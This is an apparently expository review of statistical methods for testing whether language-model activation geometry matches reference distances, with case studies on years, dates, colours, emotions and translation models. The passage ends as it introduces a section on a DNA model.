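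### Reference distances

| Reference distance | Example | How firmly we know it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical difference | Ages 34 and 50 are 16 apart | Exactly |
| Circular difference | 23:00 and 01:00 are 2 hours apart | Exactly |
| Difference on a logarithmic scale | 1990 and 1999 are 0.37 apart, but 1900 and 1909 only 0.08 | Exactly, once the researcher has chosen where the scale starts |
| Great-circle distance | Two towns on opposite sides of the 60th parallel are 6,672 km apart | To about 0.5%, if we treat the Earth as a sphere |
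| Branch length in a tree | The distance between two bacteria is the total length of the branches joining them | As an estimate that depends on the genes and the method |
| Steps in a graph defined in the prompt | Two invented towns are three roads apart | Exactly, because the researcher wrote the graph |
| Human similarity judgements | People rate pride as closer to joy than to fear | Roughly, because ratings vary between people |

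The logarithmic example uses log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. Modell and colleagues adopted this scale for that model.

A great circle is the shortest route over the surface of a sphere. For latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, its length is the Earth's radius times the angle θ, where

cos θ = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos(λ₁ − λ₂).

For the two towns in the table, this route crosses the pole. Following the parallel instead would take 10,007 km, so latitude and longitude can't simply serve as coordinates on a flat map.

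When there is no formula for the distances between concepts, people can supply them. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge, mentions explicit ratings, how often people confuse two items, and how long they take to choose between them. Collecting ratings takes a lot of work, since 100 emotions make 4,950 pairs.

An advantage of defining the graph in the prompt is that the researcher can assign words to its points at random, so the words' meanings, spellings and frequencies have no systematic relation to distances in the graph.

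The last column of the table covers only how precisely we know each distance, and a precisely known distance can still be the wrong one for the concept. Seoul and Pyongyang are about 195 km apart, but a model trained on news might reasonably place them much further apart than two cities in the same country.

### What each statistic measures

For each pair of concept values, let a be the model's distance and b the reference distance. The n values form m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the sums below are over all of them.

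Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²),

where ā and b̄ are the means. It equals 1 whenever a is a constant plus a positive multiple of b. Isometry up to scale requires that constant to be zero, and Pearson's correlation doesn't check this.

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks of the distances. It equals 1 if the two sets of distances are in the same order. Kendall's correlation, which also measures order, compares every two pairs of values and counts how often the same pair is further apart in both a and b (C) and how often the order is reversed (D). Without ties, it equals (C − D)/(C + D).

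Stress measures how far the distances are from being proportional:

stress = √(Σ(a − s·b)² / Σa²), with s = Σab / Σb².

The factor s is the best conversion from reference units to activation units, and the stress is 0 only if a = s·b for every pair. Researchers use several versions of stress, so a stress value should be reported with its formula.

The next table compares six reference distances with three sets of invented model distances.

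| Reference distance | Proportional | Constant added | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| **Pearson** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| **Spearman** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Stress** | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Adding a constant makes the longest distance 2.2 times the shortest instead of six times, yet Pearson's correlation is still 1. The saturating distances hardly grow after the third row, but Spearman's correlation is 1 because their order is unchanged, and even Pearson's is 0.87.

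A high Pearson correlation can therefore coexist with very uneven spacing. Suppose a model placed the years of the twentieth century exactly on the scale log(2019 − year). The gap between 1998 and 1999 would be almost six times the gap between 1900 and 1901, yet the correlation with calendar distance over all pairs of years would still be about 0.93. A scatter plot shows the unevenness more clearly, because pairs the same number of years apart spread over a wide range of model distances.

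Rank correlations can also compare positions instead of distances. Modell and colleagues ranked the years by their graph distance from 1900 and compared this ranking with the calendar. This tests order along the curve and ignores spacing, so switching to a logarithmic scale cannot change the result. A Kendall correlation of 0.97 for 100 positions would mean that about 74 of the 4,950 pairs of years are in the wrong order. A rank correlation of the 4,950 pairwise distances does depend on spacing, because it falls if some nine-year gaps have longer graph distances than some ten-year gaps.

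Chatterjee's ξ measures whether one quantity is a function of another, whatever the shape of that function. We sort the pairs by reference distance and rank them by the other quantity. If r_i is the rank of the i-th pair in the sorted list, and there are no ties, then

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ|r_{i+1} − r_i| / (m² − 1).

If the two quantities are unrelated, successive ranks differ on average by about a third of the list's length, and ξ is close to 0. If one is a smooth function of the other, successive ranks are similar and ξ is close to 1. For 100 points on a symmetric arch, ξ is 0.94, while Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are close to zero.

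Modell and colleagues use ξ to compare cosine similarity with squared reference distance, which Hypothesis 2 relates through an unknown function g. ξ is suitable because it doesn't require knowing g, but it doesn't quite match the hypothesis. Hypothesis 2 doesn't constrain distant pairs, so they can lower ξ even if the hypothesis is true. ξ would also be close to 1 for a perfect exponential kernel, although Theorem 1 doesn't hold for that kernel because it has a sharp point at zero.

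### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists call this way of comparing distance matrices representational similarity analysis. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed it as a way to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models. A brain region and a layer of an artificial network have no units in common, so we can't match their activity unit by unit. But we can show both the same images, compute the distance between each system's responses to every pair of images, and compare the two resulting matrices. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provided software for the method and used the same idea to relate individuals and species. Comparing distances between a model's representations of dates with distances on the calendar is the same kind of analysis, with the calendar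 in place of the second system.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, added graph distances to the method. They choose a lower cut-off l and an upper cut-off u, and join two responses with an edge if the distance between them is below u. The edge has length 0 if that distance is below l. Otherwise its length rises linearly with the distance, from 0 at l to 1 at u. The lengths of the shortest paths through this graph then replace the straight-line distances.

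An example with 40 points along a figure eight illustrates the effect. In one version the curve crosses itself in the middle, and in the other the strands pass close by without touching. The straight-line distances are almost the same in both, but the graph distances differ for a large share of the pairs because paths can take a shortcut through the crossing. Graph distance is therefore better than straight-line distance at detecting a real crossing, but it is just as sensitive to a false one created by noise.

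Lin and Kriegeskorte then tested which kind of matrix best identifies a brain region. Using scans of 24 people looking at 62 images, they tried to identify which of eight regions one person's matrix came from by comparing it with the other people's matrices. This test used cut-off distances without shortest paths. Matrices that kept most of the geometry and matrices close to a plain list of neighbours did about equally well (p = 0.434 for the difference).

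For shortest paths, they used ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, trained from different random starting weights, and tried to identify the layer. Accuracy fell steeply as l grew, because more of the distances collapsed to zero. When they added a lot of noise to matrices without shortest paths, keeping more of the geometry worked better. They conclude that topological measures should not replace geometric ones in general.

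These tests determine which of several candidates fits best. Lin and Kriegeskorte converted the distances to ranks before applying the cut-offs. Using ranks is reasonable for identifying a region, but it removes the information needed to test whether distances are proportional, so success at identification is not evidence of isometry.

### How many observations are there?

One hundred years make 4,950 pairs, but each year belongs to 99 of them. If the activation for 1944 is misplaced, it can make up to 99 distances wrong at once. With graph distances, the error can also affect distances between other years whose paths pass through 1944.

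The standard formula for the p-value of a correlation treats every pair as an independent observation. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 years, and for a correlation of 0.05 over that many independent observations, the formula gives p ≈ 0.0004. With 100 observations, the same correlation gives p ≈ 0.62. The correct p-value for distances depends on how the data arise, but the distances are not independent, because they are all computed from the same 100 years.

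To estimate the uncertainty, we can resample the years instead of the pairs. Lin and Kriegeskorte resample images and people together with replacement, rerun the analysis on each of 1,000 samples, and use the spread of the results as the standard error. Duplicates distort a k-NN graph, so it is safer to build the graph once and resample the rows and columns of its distance matrix. A year drawn twice also forms a pair with itself at distance zero in both matrices, which raises the correlation unless we leave such pairs out. This procedure doesn't account for errors in the graph, so we should also run the checks that omit values and rebuild it.

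### The Mantel test

Mantel introduced a permutation test in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. For concept values, it works as follows:

1. Compute the correlation between the model's distances and the reference distances.
2. Shuffle the labels of the concept values, so that the activation for Monday might now carry the label Thursday. This reorders the rows and columns of one matrix in the same way.
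3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat for many shuffles.
4. Add 1 to the number of shuffles whose correlation is at least as high as the original, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

The test accounts for the dependence between pairs because each shuffle moves all of a value's distances together. With 999 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001.

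For a small set, we can try every order. Seven weekdays have 7! = 5,040 orders. If the reference is circular distance, 14 of these orders (seven rotations, each forwards or backwards) leave all the reference distances unchanged. A model with a perfect ring of weekdays therefore has the maximum correlation in 14 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 14/5,040, or about 0.0028.

This limit matters when a researcher searches through layers. If they test 32 layers and divide the usual 5% threshold by 32, the new threshold is 0.0016, which is below the lowest p-value possible for a ring of weekdays. A better approach is to record the highest correlation across all layers for each order, then compare the original order's highest correlation with the others. The lowest possible p-value is higher for smaller circles, at 1/12 for five values and 1/3 for the four seasons.

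A small p-value shows only that the labels are not arranged at random. Suppose a model puts January to June at one point and July to December at another. The distances between months then have a correlation of 0.54 with circular month distance. Of the 462 ways to divide twelve months into two groups of six, only the six that cut the year into two unbroken halves give a correlation this high, so p = 6/462, or 0.013. The result is significant even though the model has no ring of months and no order within either half.

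### When both quantities vary smoothly

Guillot and Rousset (2011) showed in *Dismantling the Mantel tests* that the Mantel test can produce many false positives. They simulated pairs of random landscapes in which nearby sites have similar values, a property called autocorrelation. The two landscapes in each pair were independent, so a test at the 5% level should have found a relation in 5% of cases. With 50 sites and the strongest autocorrelation they tried, it found one in 25% to 40% of cases. With 200 sites, it found one in up to 55%.

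Two smooth landscapes often resemble each other by chance, since each may be high on one side and low on the other. Shuffling one of them destroys its smoothness, which makes such a resemblance rare. The test therefore compares the observed correlation with correlations that vary too little.

A common remedy is the partial Mantel test, which first removes the part of each distance that a straight-line fit on geographic distance predicts. Guillot and Rousset found that it hardly helps, because the landscapes are much more complicated than a straight-line trend. When they paired real elevations at 196 sites in Cameroon with simulated data as smooth as actual infection rates in the area, the partial test gave false positives in 27.5% of cases.

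*Mantel test*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, repeats the advice to use the test only for hypotheses about distances. Isometry seems to be such a hypothesis. But Guillot and Rousset object to this kind of advice, arguing that a hypothesis describes how the underlying data arise and that a distance matrix is only one way to represent those data.

They do accept the test when one side is a fixed position and the question is whether the other side varies with position at all. Comparing dates with the calendar is close to this case, because the calendar is fixed and the null hypothesis is that activations have no systematic relation to the date. The test is harder to justify when a researcher wants to know why the dates are spaced as they are, for example whether the spacing follows how often each date appears in text. Frequency and activations may both change gradually over the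 year, so shuffling the dates could make a chance resemblance look significant.

For data on a regular grid, Guillot and Rousset mention shifting one variable instead of shuffling it. A researcher could move the frequencies around the year by a random number of days, which keeps them smooth. There are 365 shifts, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/365. The same method can't test for a match with calendar distances, because moving every date by the same number of days doesn't change any of the circular distances.

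### A case with 88 languages

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. It examines how NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, represents 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages. The distance between two languages is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors for the same concept, averaged over all concepts. These distances are computed directly, without a graph, but they raise the same statistical questions.

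The reference distance is available for 88 of the languages. It comes from phonetic spellings of about 40 basic words per language. For each word, Mathewson counts the fewest single-symbol changes needed to turn one language's spelling into the other's and divides by the length of the longer spelling.

Over all 3,828 pairs of languages, the Spearman correlation is 0.13 when the words appear in an English sentence (p = 0.020) and 0.24 when they appear alone (p = 0.001). Within subfamilies such as Romance or Bantu (321 pairs), it is 0.65. Mathewson attributes the difference to the reference distances. Unrelated languages make up 82% of the pairs, and almost all of these have reference distances between 0.90 and 1.00. The measure can't show which of two pairs is more distantly related when the languages in each pair share no recognisable words. Among the unrelated pairs, the correlation is 0.04.

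For the correlation of 0.65, the ordinary test gives p = 2.40 × 10⁻⁴⁰, but this figure is unusable because the 321 pairs share languages. Mathewson also runs a block permutation, which exchanges languages only within their own subfamily, so that differences between subfamilies can't produce the result. This gives p = 1.00 × 10⁻⁴, the smallest value possible with 9,999 permutations. No permutation did as well as the real labels, and the evidence may be stronger than this value indicates. Block permutation is also limited, because close relatives within a subfamily resemble each other in many ways, and exchanging them breaks up all of these resemblances together.

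The study's analysis of pairs of concepts is less careful. It finds that two concepts are closer together in the model if many languages use one word for both, as with "skin" and "bark". The average similarity is 0.37 for pairs that share a word in at least three language families and 0.29 for pairs that never do. The p-value of 1.55 × 10⁻³³ comes from a test that treats the pairs as independent, although all 5,050 possible pairs come from 101 concepts. The difference may well be real, but shuffling the concepts would better measure the evidence for it.

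### Confounds

The same match could come from a confound, meaning another property of the inputs. Related languages often share a script, for example, so the model may represent their words similarly for reasons unrelated to ancestry. Mathewson looks separately at 53 pairs of languages that belong to the same subfamily but use different scripts, such as Hindi and Urdu. The correlation for these pairs is 0.57 in the English sentence and 0.60 for words alone, so a shared script can't account for most of the result.

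Spelling has a larger effect elsewhere in the study. Modern words such as "radio" and "coffee" have more similar vectors across languages than the basic vocabulary (an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80), but their spellings also overlap twice as much. Basic nouns also aligned better across languages than other concrete nouns. The tokenizer splits the basic nouns into fewer pieces, an average of 1.73 per word compared with 2.21, and after Mathewson adjusted for this, no clear difference remained (p = 0.510).

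Dates have a similar problem. Suppose a model gives every month name and every day number its own random vector, all at right angles and of equal length, and represents a date as the sum of the two. The model contains no information about the order of the months or days, but two dates in the same month are still closer than most other pairs because they share a vector. Over all pairs of the 365 dates, straight-line distance in this model has a correlation of about 0.38 with calendar distance, which would be highly significant in a Mantel test.

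Word frequency is harder to rule out because it can change gradually along with the concept. Recent years, for example, may be more common in the training text than earlier ones. For DNA, the corresponding confound is GC content, the share of the letters G and C in a genome, which is often similar in related species. A researcher can compute a distance matrix for the confound and check how well it matches the model's distances. Removing the confound's effect with a partial Mantel test is risky for the reasons Guillot and Rousset give. It is better to choose inputs that separate the confound from the concept, as the pairs with different scripts do.

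### Baselines

A correlation is easier to interpret next to the one a simpler explanation predicts. For a claim about geodesic distance, the most important comparison is with straight-line distance between the same vectors. If straight-line distance matches the reference equally well, the result gives no reason to measure along a curve. Researchers should report both correlations and resample the concept values to see whether the difference is stable.

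An untrained model, with the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights, shows how much of the match comes from the inputs. It would reproduce much of the shared-month effect in the example above. A trained model has to match the calendar clearly better than the untrained one before we can attribute the calendar's geometry to training. The untrained model can't rule out word frequency as an explanation, because a model only acquires frequency effects by training on text.

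Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels shows what results to expect by chance. If the researcher used the labels to choose a layer, a number of components or a value of k, they have to make that choice again for each shuffle, using the shuffled labels. Shuffling only at the last step would compare the best of many real results with random results that were not selected in the same way.

Testing on held-out values guards against choosing a favourable reference scale, as well as favourable components. When the values are years, it is best to hold out whole decades, because neighbouring years have similar activations and a random selection would leave most held-out years next to years the researcher had already used.

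## What was found for years, dates, colours and emotions?

Modell and colleagues compared distance along the manifold with a reference distance for three concepts. The match was close for the dates of the year and weak for colours. For the years of the twentieth century, it was close only after they replaced calendar time with a logarithmic scale. Other researchers have since studied time and emotions in newer models, mostly with different measures of distance.

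### The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2

Modell and colleagues took the activations for years from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. With k = 10, the ranking of the years by graph distance from the average for 1900 had a Kendall correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation above 0.99 with calendar order.

Modell and colleagues then plotted the graph distance between each pair of activations against the number of years between them. Isometry up to scale would put the points on a straight line through the origin, but they scattered widely, and pairs of recent years were further apart on the manifold than equally separated pairs of early years. They concluded that the evidence was against isometry with the calendar. They give no correlation for this comparison, but even a high one would not have ruled out uneven spacing.

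Next they tried log(2019 − year) as the position of each year. On this scale, the distance between two years depends on the ratio of their distances from 2019. The years 1919, 1969 and 1994 came 100, 50 and 25 years before 2019, so 1919 is as far from 1969 as 1969 is from 1994. The graph distances now had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with these reference distances, and Chatterjee's ξ between cosine similarity and squared reference distance was 0.84.

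### How much does the logarithmic fit show?

A scale that lists each year's position along the curve would always fit perfectly. A good fit is therefore informative only if the scale is much simpler than such a list, or if someone predicted it.

The logarithmic scale is much simpler. It describes all 99 gaps between a hundred years with a single constant, 2019, so it is a useful summary of how GPT-2 spaces the years. But Modell and colleagues chose it after calendar distance had failed to match the model's spacing, and several other scales would have fitted about as well. The table shows the correlation we would get with log(2019 − year) if the model's true spacing followed a different rule exactly.

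| True spacing of the years | Pearson correlation with log(2019 − year) |
|---|---|
| log(2010 − year) | 1.00 |
| log(2030 − year) | 1.00 |
| log(2050 − year) | 0.99 |
| Square root of (2019 − year) | 0.98 |
| Calendar | 0.93 |

A correlation of 0.99 is good evidence against even spacing, but it barely constrains the constant, because 2050 would fit nearly as well as 2019. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. Their choice suggests that the model measures time back from its own present, but the data only show that the gaps widen towards the end of the century roughly as a logarithm predicts.

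The higher frequency of recent years in text and distortion by the SAE, both mentioned earlier, could also produce this widening, even without a reference point in the present.

### Fixing the scale in advance

A stronger test would fix the constant for each model before measuring any distances. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to do this. The researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They defined a model's implicit current year as the first year for which the past tense is less likely. Across 13 models that had not been trained to follow instructions, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

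A researcher could find this year for several models, use it as the constant in the logarithm, and check whether each model's own constant fits better than the others'. The test should include years after 1999, because the predictions for 1900 to 1999 are too similar to tell apart reliably. Suppose one model's constant is 2021 and another's is 2024. The stretch from 1990 to 1999 should then be 0.25 times as long as the stretch from 1900 to 1990 in the first model and 0.24 times in the second. The stretch from 2010 to 2019 should be 0.71 times as long as the stretch from 1900 to 2010 in the first model and 0.47 times in the second.

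The open model OLMo2-7B would allow a cleaner comparison. Its developers trained it in two stages on different data, and van Adrichem and colleagues found that its implicit year moved from 2022 to 2024 between the stages. If the spacing of years depends on the model's implicit year, the curve should change predictably between these stages. Giving a different date in the prompt would probably not work, because this changed models' stated year in 94.6% of cases but their implicit year in only 1.7%.

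They also found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's activations that carries the information needed to choose the tense. When they replaced a year's position along this direction with that of another year, the predicted tense usually changed to match the other year. So the activation for a year contains information about whether it lies before or after the model's present. But tense has only two values here, and a model could encode it without stretching the 1990s relative to the 1900s.

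### Do newer models compress time in the same way?

There is some evidence that they do, but it comes mainly from what the models output. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance and tested which of three formulas predicted it best:

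- the difference between the logarithms of the two years
- the number of single-digit edits that turn one year into the other
- a logarithmic distance measured from 2025

The last formula gives the difference between log|2025 − i| and log|2025 − j| when years i and j are on the same side of 2025, and their sum when they are on opposite sides.

In most models, the distance measured from 2025 fitted best when the prompt called the values years, while the plain logarithm fitted best when it called the same values numbers. The plain logarithm is close to even spacing over this range, because the step from 1525 to 1526 is only about 1.7 times the step from 2523 to 2524. The result for years therefore suggests that models distinguish years near the present more finely, as GPT-2's activations do.

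Li and colleagues fixed the reference year instead of fitting it, which makes their result stronger evidence than one from a scale chosen for its fit. But they used 2025 for every model, so they did not test whether the reference point follows the training data. In a separate analysis, they estimated the reference year by finding where neighbouring years received the lowest similarity ratings. They got 2024 for GPT-4o and 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, but 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. Van Adrichem and colleagues found an implicit year of 2022 for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the same family. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the years also affect their estimates.

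They also examined neurons in the ten open models. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of these neurons responded more strongly to a value when it was labelled as a year than when it was labelled as a number. In the larger models, the average activity of the most selective of these neurons was lowest near the present and rose towards both the past and the future. In layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, the best layer for that model, a logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 75.6% of the variation in this average for past years. Because the average is a single number, it doesn't measure the length of the curve that the full activations trace.

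In *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), four other models rated events as less similar to the present the further away in time they were, up to 50 years in either direction. Beyond that, the ratings from Qwen3-30B stayed flat near zero. Distance on a logarithmic scale would keep growing, by as much between 50 and 500 years as between 5 and 50. The ratings may have flattened only because the model had no lower rating to give, which is a general weakness of using ratings to measure distance.

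### Dates and colours in text embeddings

For dates, Modell and colleagues used a large text-embedding model from OpenAI and compared graph distance with the number of days between dates, counted around the year. They had chosen this reference before the comparison and did not need to change it. The Pearson correlation was 0.97.

Cosine similarity did not match calendar distance for dates that are far apart, which the theory allows. The researchers don't report how well straight-line distance matches calendar distance, so it is unclear how much measuring along the curve helped.

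A correlation of 0.97 is compatible with uneven spacing. If the gaps between consecutive dates widened and narrowed smoothly over the year, with the widest 1.6 times the narrowest, the correlation would be about 0.97 even without noise. Even spacing with some noise could give the same value. A researcher could distinguish the two by measuring the length of the curve within each month and repeating the measurement with differently worded prompts. If the spacing is uneven, the same months should be long or short each time. The result also depends on first projecting the embeddings onto a few principal components.

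For colours, the prompts stated an object's colour and then asked for it. The embeddings formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. Modell and colleagues still call isometry only "weakly plausible" for colours.

Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of wheel. On the wheel that most software uses, yellow is 60 degrees from red and 180 degrees from blue. On the traditional painter's wheel, red, yellow and blue are each 120 degrees apart. The two wheels imply different distances but put the colours in the same order, so the order of colours around the loop doesn't show which wheel is the right reference.

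Modell and colleagues suggest that the model represents colours as a cycle of hues instead of by wavelength or by RGB values, the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen mixes. The loop is evidence against wavelength, which puts red and violet at opposite ends of a line, but it is weaker evidence against RGB. Fully saturated colours of equal brightness form a closed path through RGB space, and software usually defines hue as position along that path. Since the researchers excluded weakly saturated and very bright colours, distances along the loop would be similar whether the model represented hue or RGB values. Including pale and dark colours would distinguish the two accounts, because these colours lie off the path.

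### Scoring several shapes at once

The studies above compare the model with one or a few reference distances. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare seven candidate shapes, including a line, a circle, a semicircle and a set of separate clusters. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a shape and compute the distance d_ij it implies between each pair of concept values.
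2. Use classical scaling to place the values in up to three dimensions so that their straight-line distances approximate d_ij.
3. Fit a linear map W that sends each activation x_i as close as possible to the position of its value. A small penalty on large weights reduces overfitting.
4. Apply W to activations left out of the fit and compute

S = Σ(‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij².

A lower S means a better fit, but Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.9 means S = 0.055. The typical error is the square root of S, or about 23% of the typical distance.

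Each prompt described three people and gave a date, time or other expression of time for each, then asked a question such as who was the oldest. The prompts for twentieth-century dates named events, such as the day Pius X became pope, so the model had to recall their dates. The table gives the scores at the last token of the prompt for five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The last column comes from a control with shuffled labels, which the researchers ran on three of these models.

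| Concept | Best shape | Score | Score with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in the year | Circle | 2.5–3.3 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Twentieth-century events | Semicircle | 2.0–2.6 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Frequencies, from daily to every six years | Logarithmic line | 3.7–3.9 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Durations, from a day to four years | Logarithmic line | 2.8–3.4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Times of day | Circle (semicircle in Gemma) | 1.1–1.5 | 0.7–1.0 |

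It is better to compare the scores with those for shuffled labels than with zero. By that standard, the circle of dates is clear, but the circle of times is doubtful. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score for times of day was only 0.07 above the shuffled score. However, Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle earlier in the prompt, at the token for the time itself.

They also warn that the logarithmic lines could be an artefact of the dataset, because the frequencies and durations they chose were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically.

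The differences between the leading shapes are often small. For twentieth-century events in Llama-3.1-8B, the semicircle scored 2.07, a semicircle with logarithmic spacing 2.01 and a straight line 1.91. Cross-validation could not separate the top shapes, so the researchers drew 500 bootstrap samples and found that the best shape was significantly better than the rest for all but one task. This result is hard to interpret because all 500 samples come from the same data, and drawing more of them would eventually make even a tiny difference significant.

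The semicircle spaces dates evenly along its arc, but this doesn't rule out the logarithmic scale in GPT-2, because the study didn't test that scale. Its logarithmic shapes use the logarithm of a label that runs from 0 to 1, which stretches the start of the century, whereas GPT-2 stretches the end. A simple extension would be to test log(c − year), with c fixed by each model's implicit current year.

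Unlike graph distance, this method uses a linear map that can discard any part of the activations that doesn't fit the chosen shape. Keeping only the first two coordinates of the example curve from the theory, for instance, turns it into a perfect circle. If weighted sums of an activation's coordinates can give both the year and its logarithm, the method can find an evenly spaced line and a logarithmic one in the same data. The shuffled labels make overfitting an unlikely explanation for a high score. A high score shows that the activations contain the shape, but not that distances along the whole manifold match the reference.

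The same caution applies to their test on cities. In three models, a sphere (scores of 2.1 to 2.3) fitted better than a flat map (1.8 to 1.9) and slightly better than great-circle distance (2.0 to 2.1). The method compares straight-line distances after the projection, and these cut through the sphere instead of following its surface, so the result is not evidence against great-circle distance as the reference for a geodesic.

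The best-fitting shape for dates depended on the question. When the prompts gave dates and asked who was born first, the activations at the last token formed a circle. They formed four clusters, with scores of 6.0 to 8.5, when the prompts gave similar dates but asked who was born in a particular season. Distances measured at the last token would then fit the calendar badly, even though the earlier date tokens still formed a circle. Any claim about how a model represents dates therefore needs to specify the token and the task.

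### Emotions

Emotions have no obvious metric, but psychologists often describe them by valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how intense or activating it is. Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to have high arousal, so a plot of arousal against valence forms a V with neutral at the bottom.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for this structure in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked the models to identify the emotion in Reddit comments that people had labelled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral one. Gemma was right only 19.4% of the time, and Mistral only 13.7%. The researchers kept only the activations from correct answers, and only the categories with at least 100 such activations, which left 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

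For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the activations to tell the two apart, and used its accuracy on new examples as the distance instead of measuring distances between activations directly. An accuracy near 0.5 means that the emotions overlap, and an accuracy of 1 means that they are completely separate. They then mapped the emotions from these distances, using classical scaling for straight-line distances and Isomap for graph distances.

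The straight-line maps resembled human ratings of valence and arousal in many layers. The researchers rotated and rescaled each two-dimensional map to match the ratings as closely as possible, then repeated this with shuffled labels. The match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama-3-70B's 80. About 5% of each model's layers would be significant by chance, although neighbouring layers are not independent tests. The maps also resembled the ratings when the researchers used cosine distance between average activations instead of classifier accuracy.

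To find out whether graph distances described the emotions better, Choi and Weber used trustworthiness. This measures how many false neighbours a map creates, meaning points that are close together on the map but not in the original data. For n points and neighbourhoods of size k,

T(k) = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j (r_i(j) − k).

The inner sum covers the false neighbours of i, which are the points j among the k nearest to i on the map but not in the original data. Here r_i(j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in the original data. A trustworthiness of 1 means there are no false neighbours. Suppose we map 20 emotions with k = 3, and each emotion has one false neighbour that ranks tenth in the original data. Each false neighbour adds 10 − 3 = 7 to the sum, so the total is 140 and T is 1 − 140/900, or about 0.84.

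The next table shows how much higher the average trustworthiness was for Isomap than for classical scaling.

| Dimensions of the map | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.099 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.024 |
| 3 | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| 4 | 0.011 | −0.011 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

Isomap helped substantially only when the map had one dimension. For Gemma, the gain was about as large as the one from removing every false neighbour in the example. The researchers attribute the improvement to Isomap unrolling the V into a line from negative emotions through neutral to positive ones, whereas classical scaling has to flatten it. With two dimensions, a map based on straight-line distances can show the V, and Isomap's advantage disappears. They also chose k to maximise Isomap's trustworthiness, which if anything favoured Isomap in the comparison.

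Trustworthiness depends only on which points are neighbours, so it can't show whether a map keeps distances in proportion. A map could stretch one arm of the V to twice its proper length without creating any false neighbours. The result therefore shows that two straight axes preserve the neighbourhoods of emotions about as well as graph distances do, but it doesn't test isometry.

Choi and Weber also calculated the ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance, which ranged from 1.00 at the 10th percentile to 1.80 at the 90th in Gemma, and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. They take these ratios as a sign of modest curvature, but their definition of distance could explain much of the pattern. Gemma's classifiers had an average accuracy above 0.9 in every layer, so most emotions were almost equally far apart. If two emotions have no edge between them, the shortest path goes through at least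 one other emotion. Two steps of 0.9 add up to 1.8, while the direct distance can't exceed 1. Ratios near 1.8 could therefore appear even if the emotions didn't lie on a curve.

The ratios below 1 in Mistral can't come from curvature either. A path through a third emotion is never shorter than the direct distance when all distances lie between 0.5 and 1. These ratios probably arose from fitting the two sets of distances into a few dimensions before comparing them.

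Choi and Weber compared the human ratings only with two-dimensional maps, so it remains unknown whether distance along a manifold of emotions matches human judgements better than straight-line distance. A direct test would build the graph from the activations themselves and compare distances along it with distances between the ratings.

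## Do distances inside a DNA model follow the tree of life?

A family tree of thousands of bacteria has far more structure than a line of years or a circle of dates, because it splits thousands of times and its branches differ in length. If a model's distances match such a tree, a lucky choice of scale is a much less likely explanation. In August 2025, Goodfire reported such a match for Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA. A replication two months later found much weaker correlations, and neither study ruled out a simpler explanation based on how often short DNA sequences occur.

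DNA is a sequence of four bases, written A, C, G and T, and Evo 2 learned to predict each base from the ones before it. Its developers trained it on DNA from more than 100,000 species, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). A group of three bases, called a codon, encodes one amino acid of a protein, and most amino acids have several possible codons. Species differ in which codons they prefer, so recognising the species helps the model predict the next base. Close relatives tend to have similar preferences, and Goodfire suggests that training therefore places their activations closer together than those of distant species.

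### How Goodfire measured the distances

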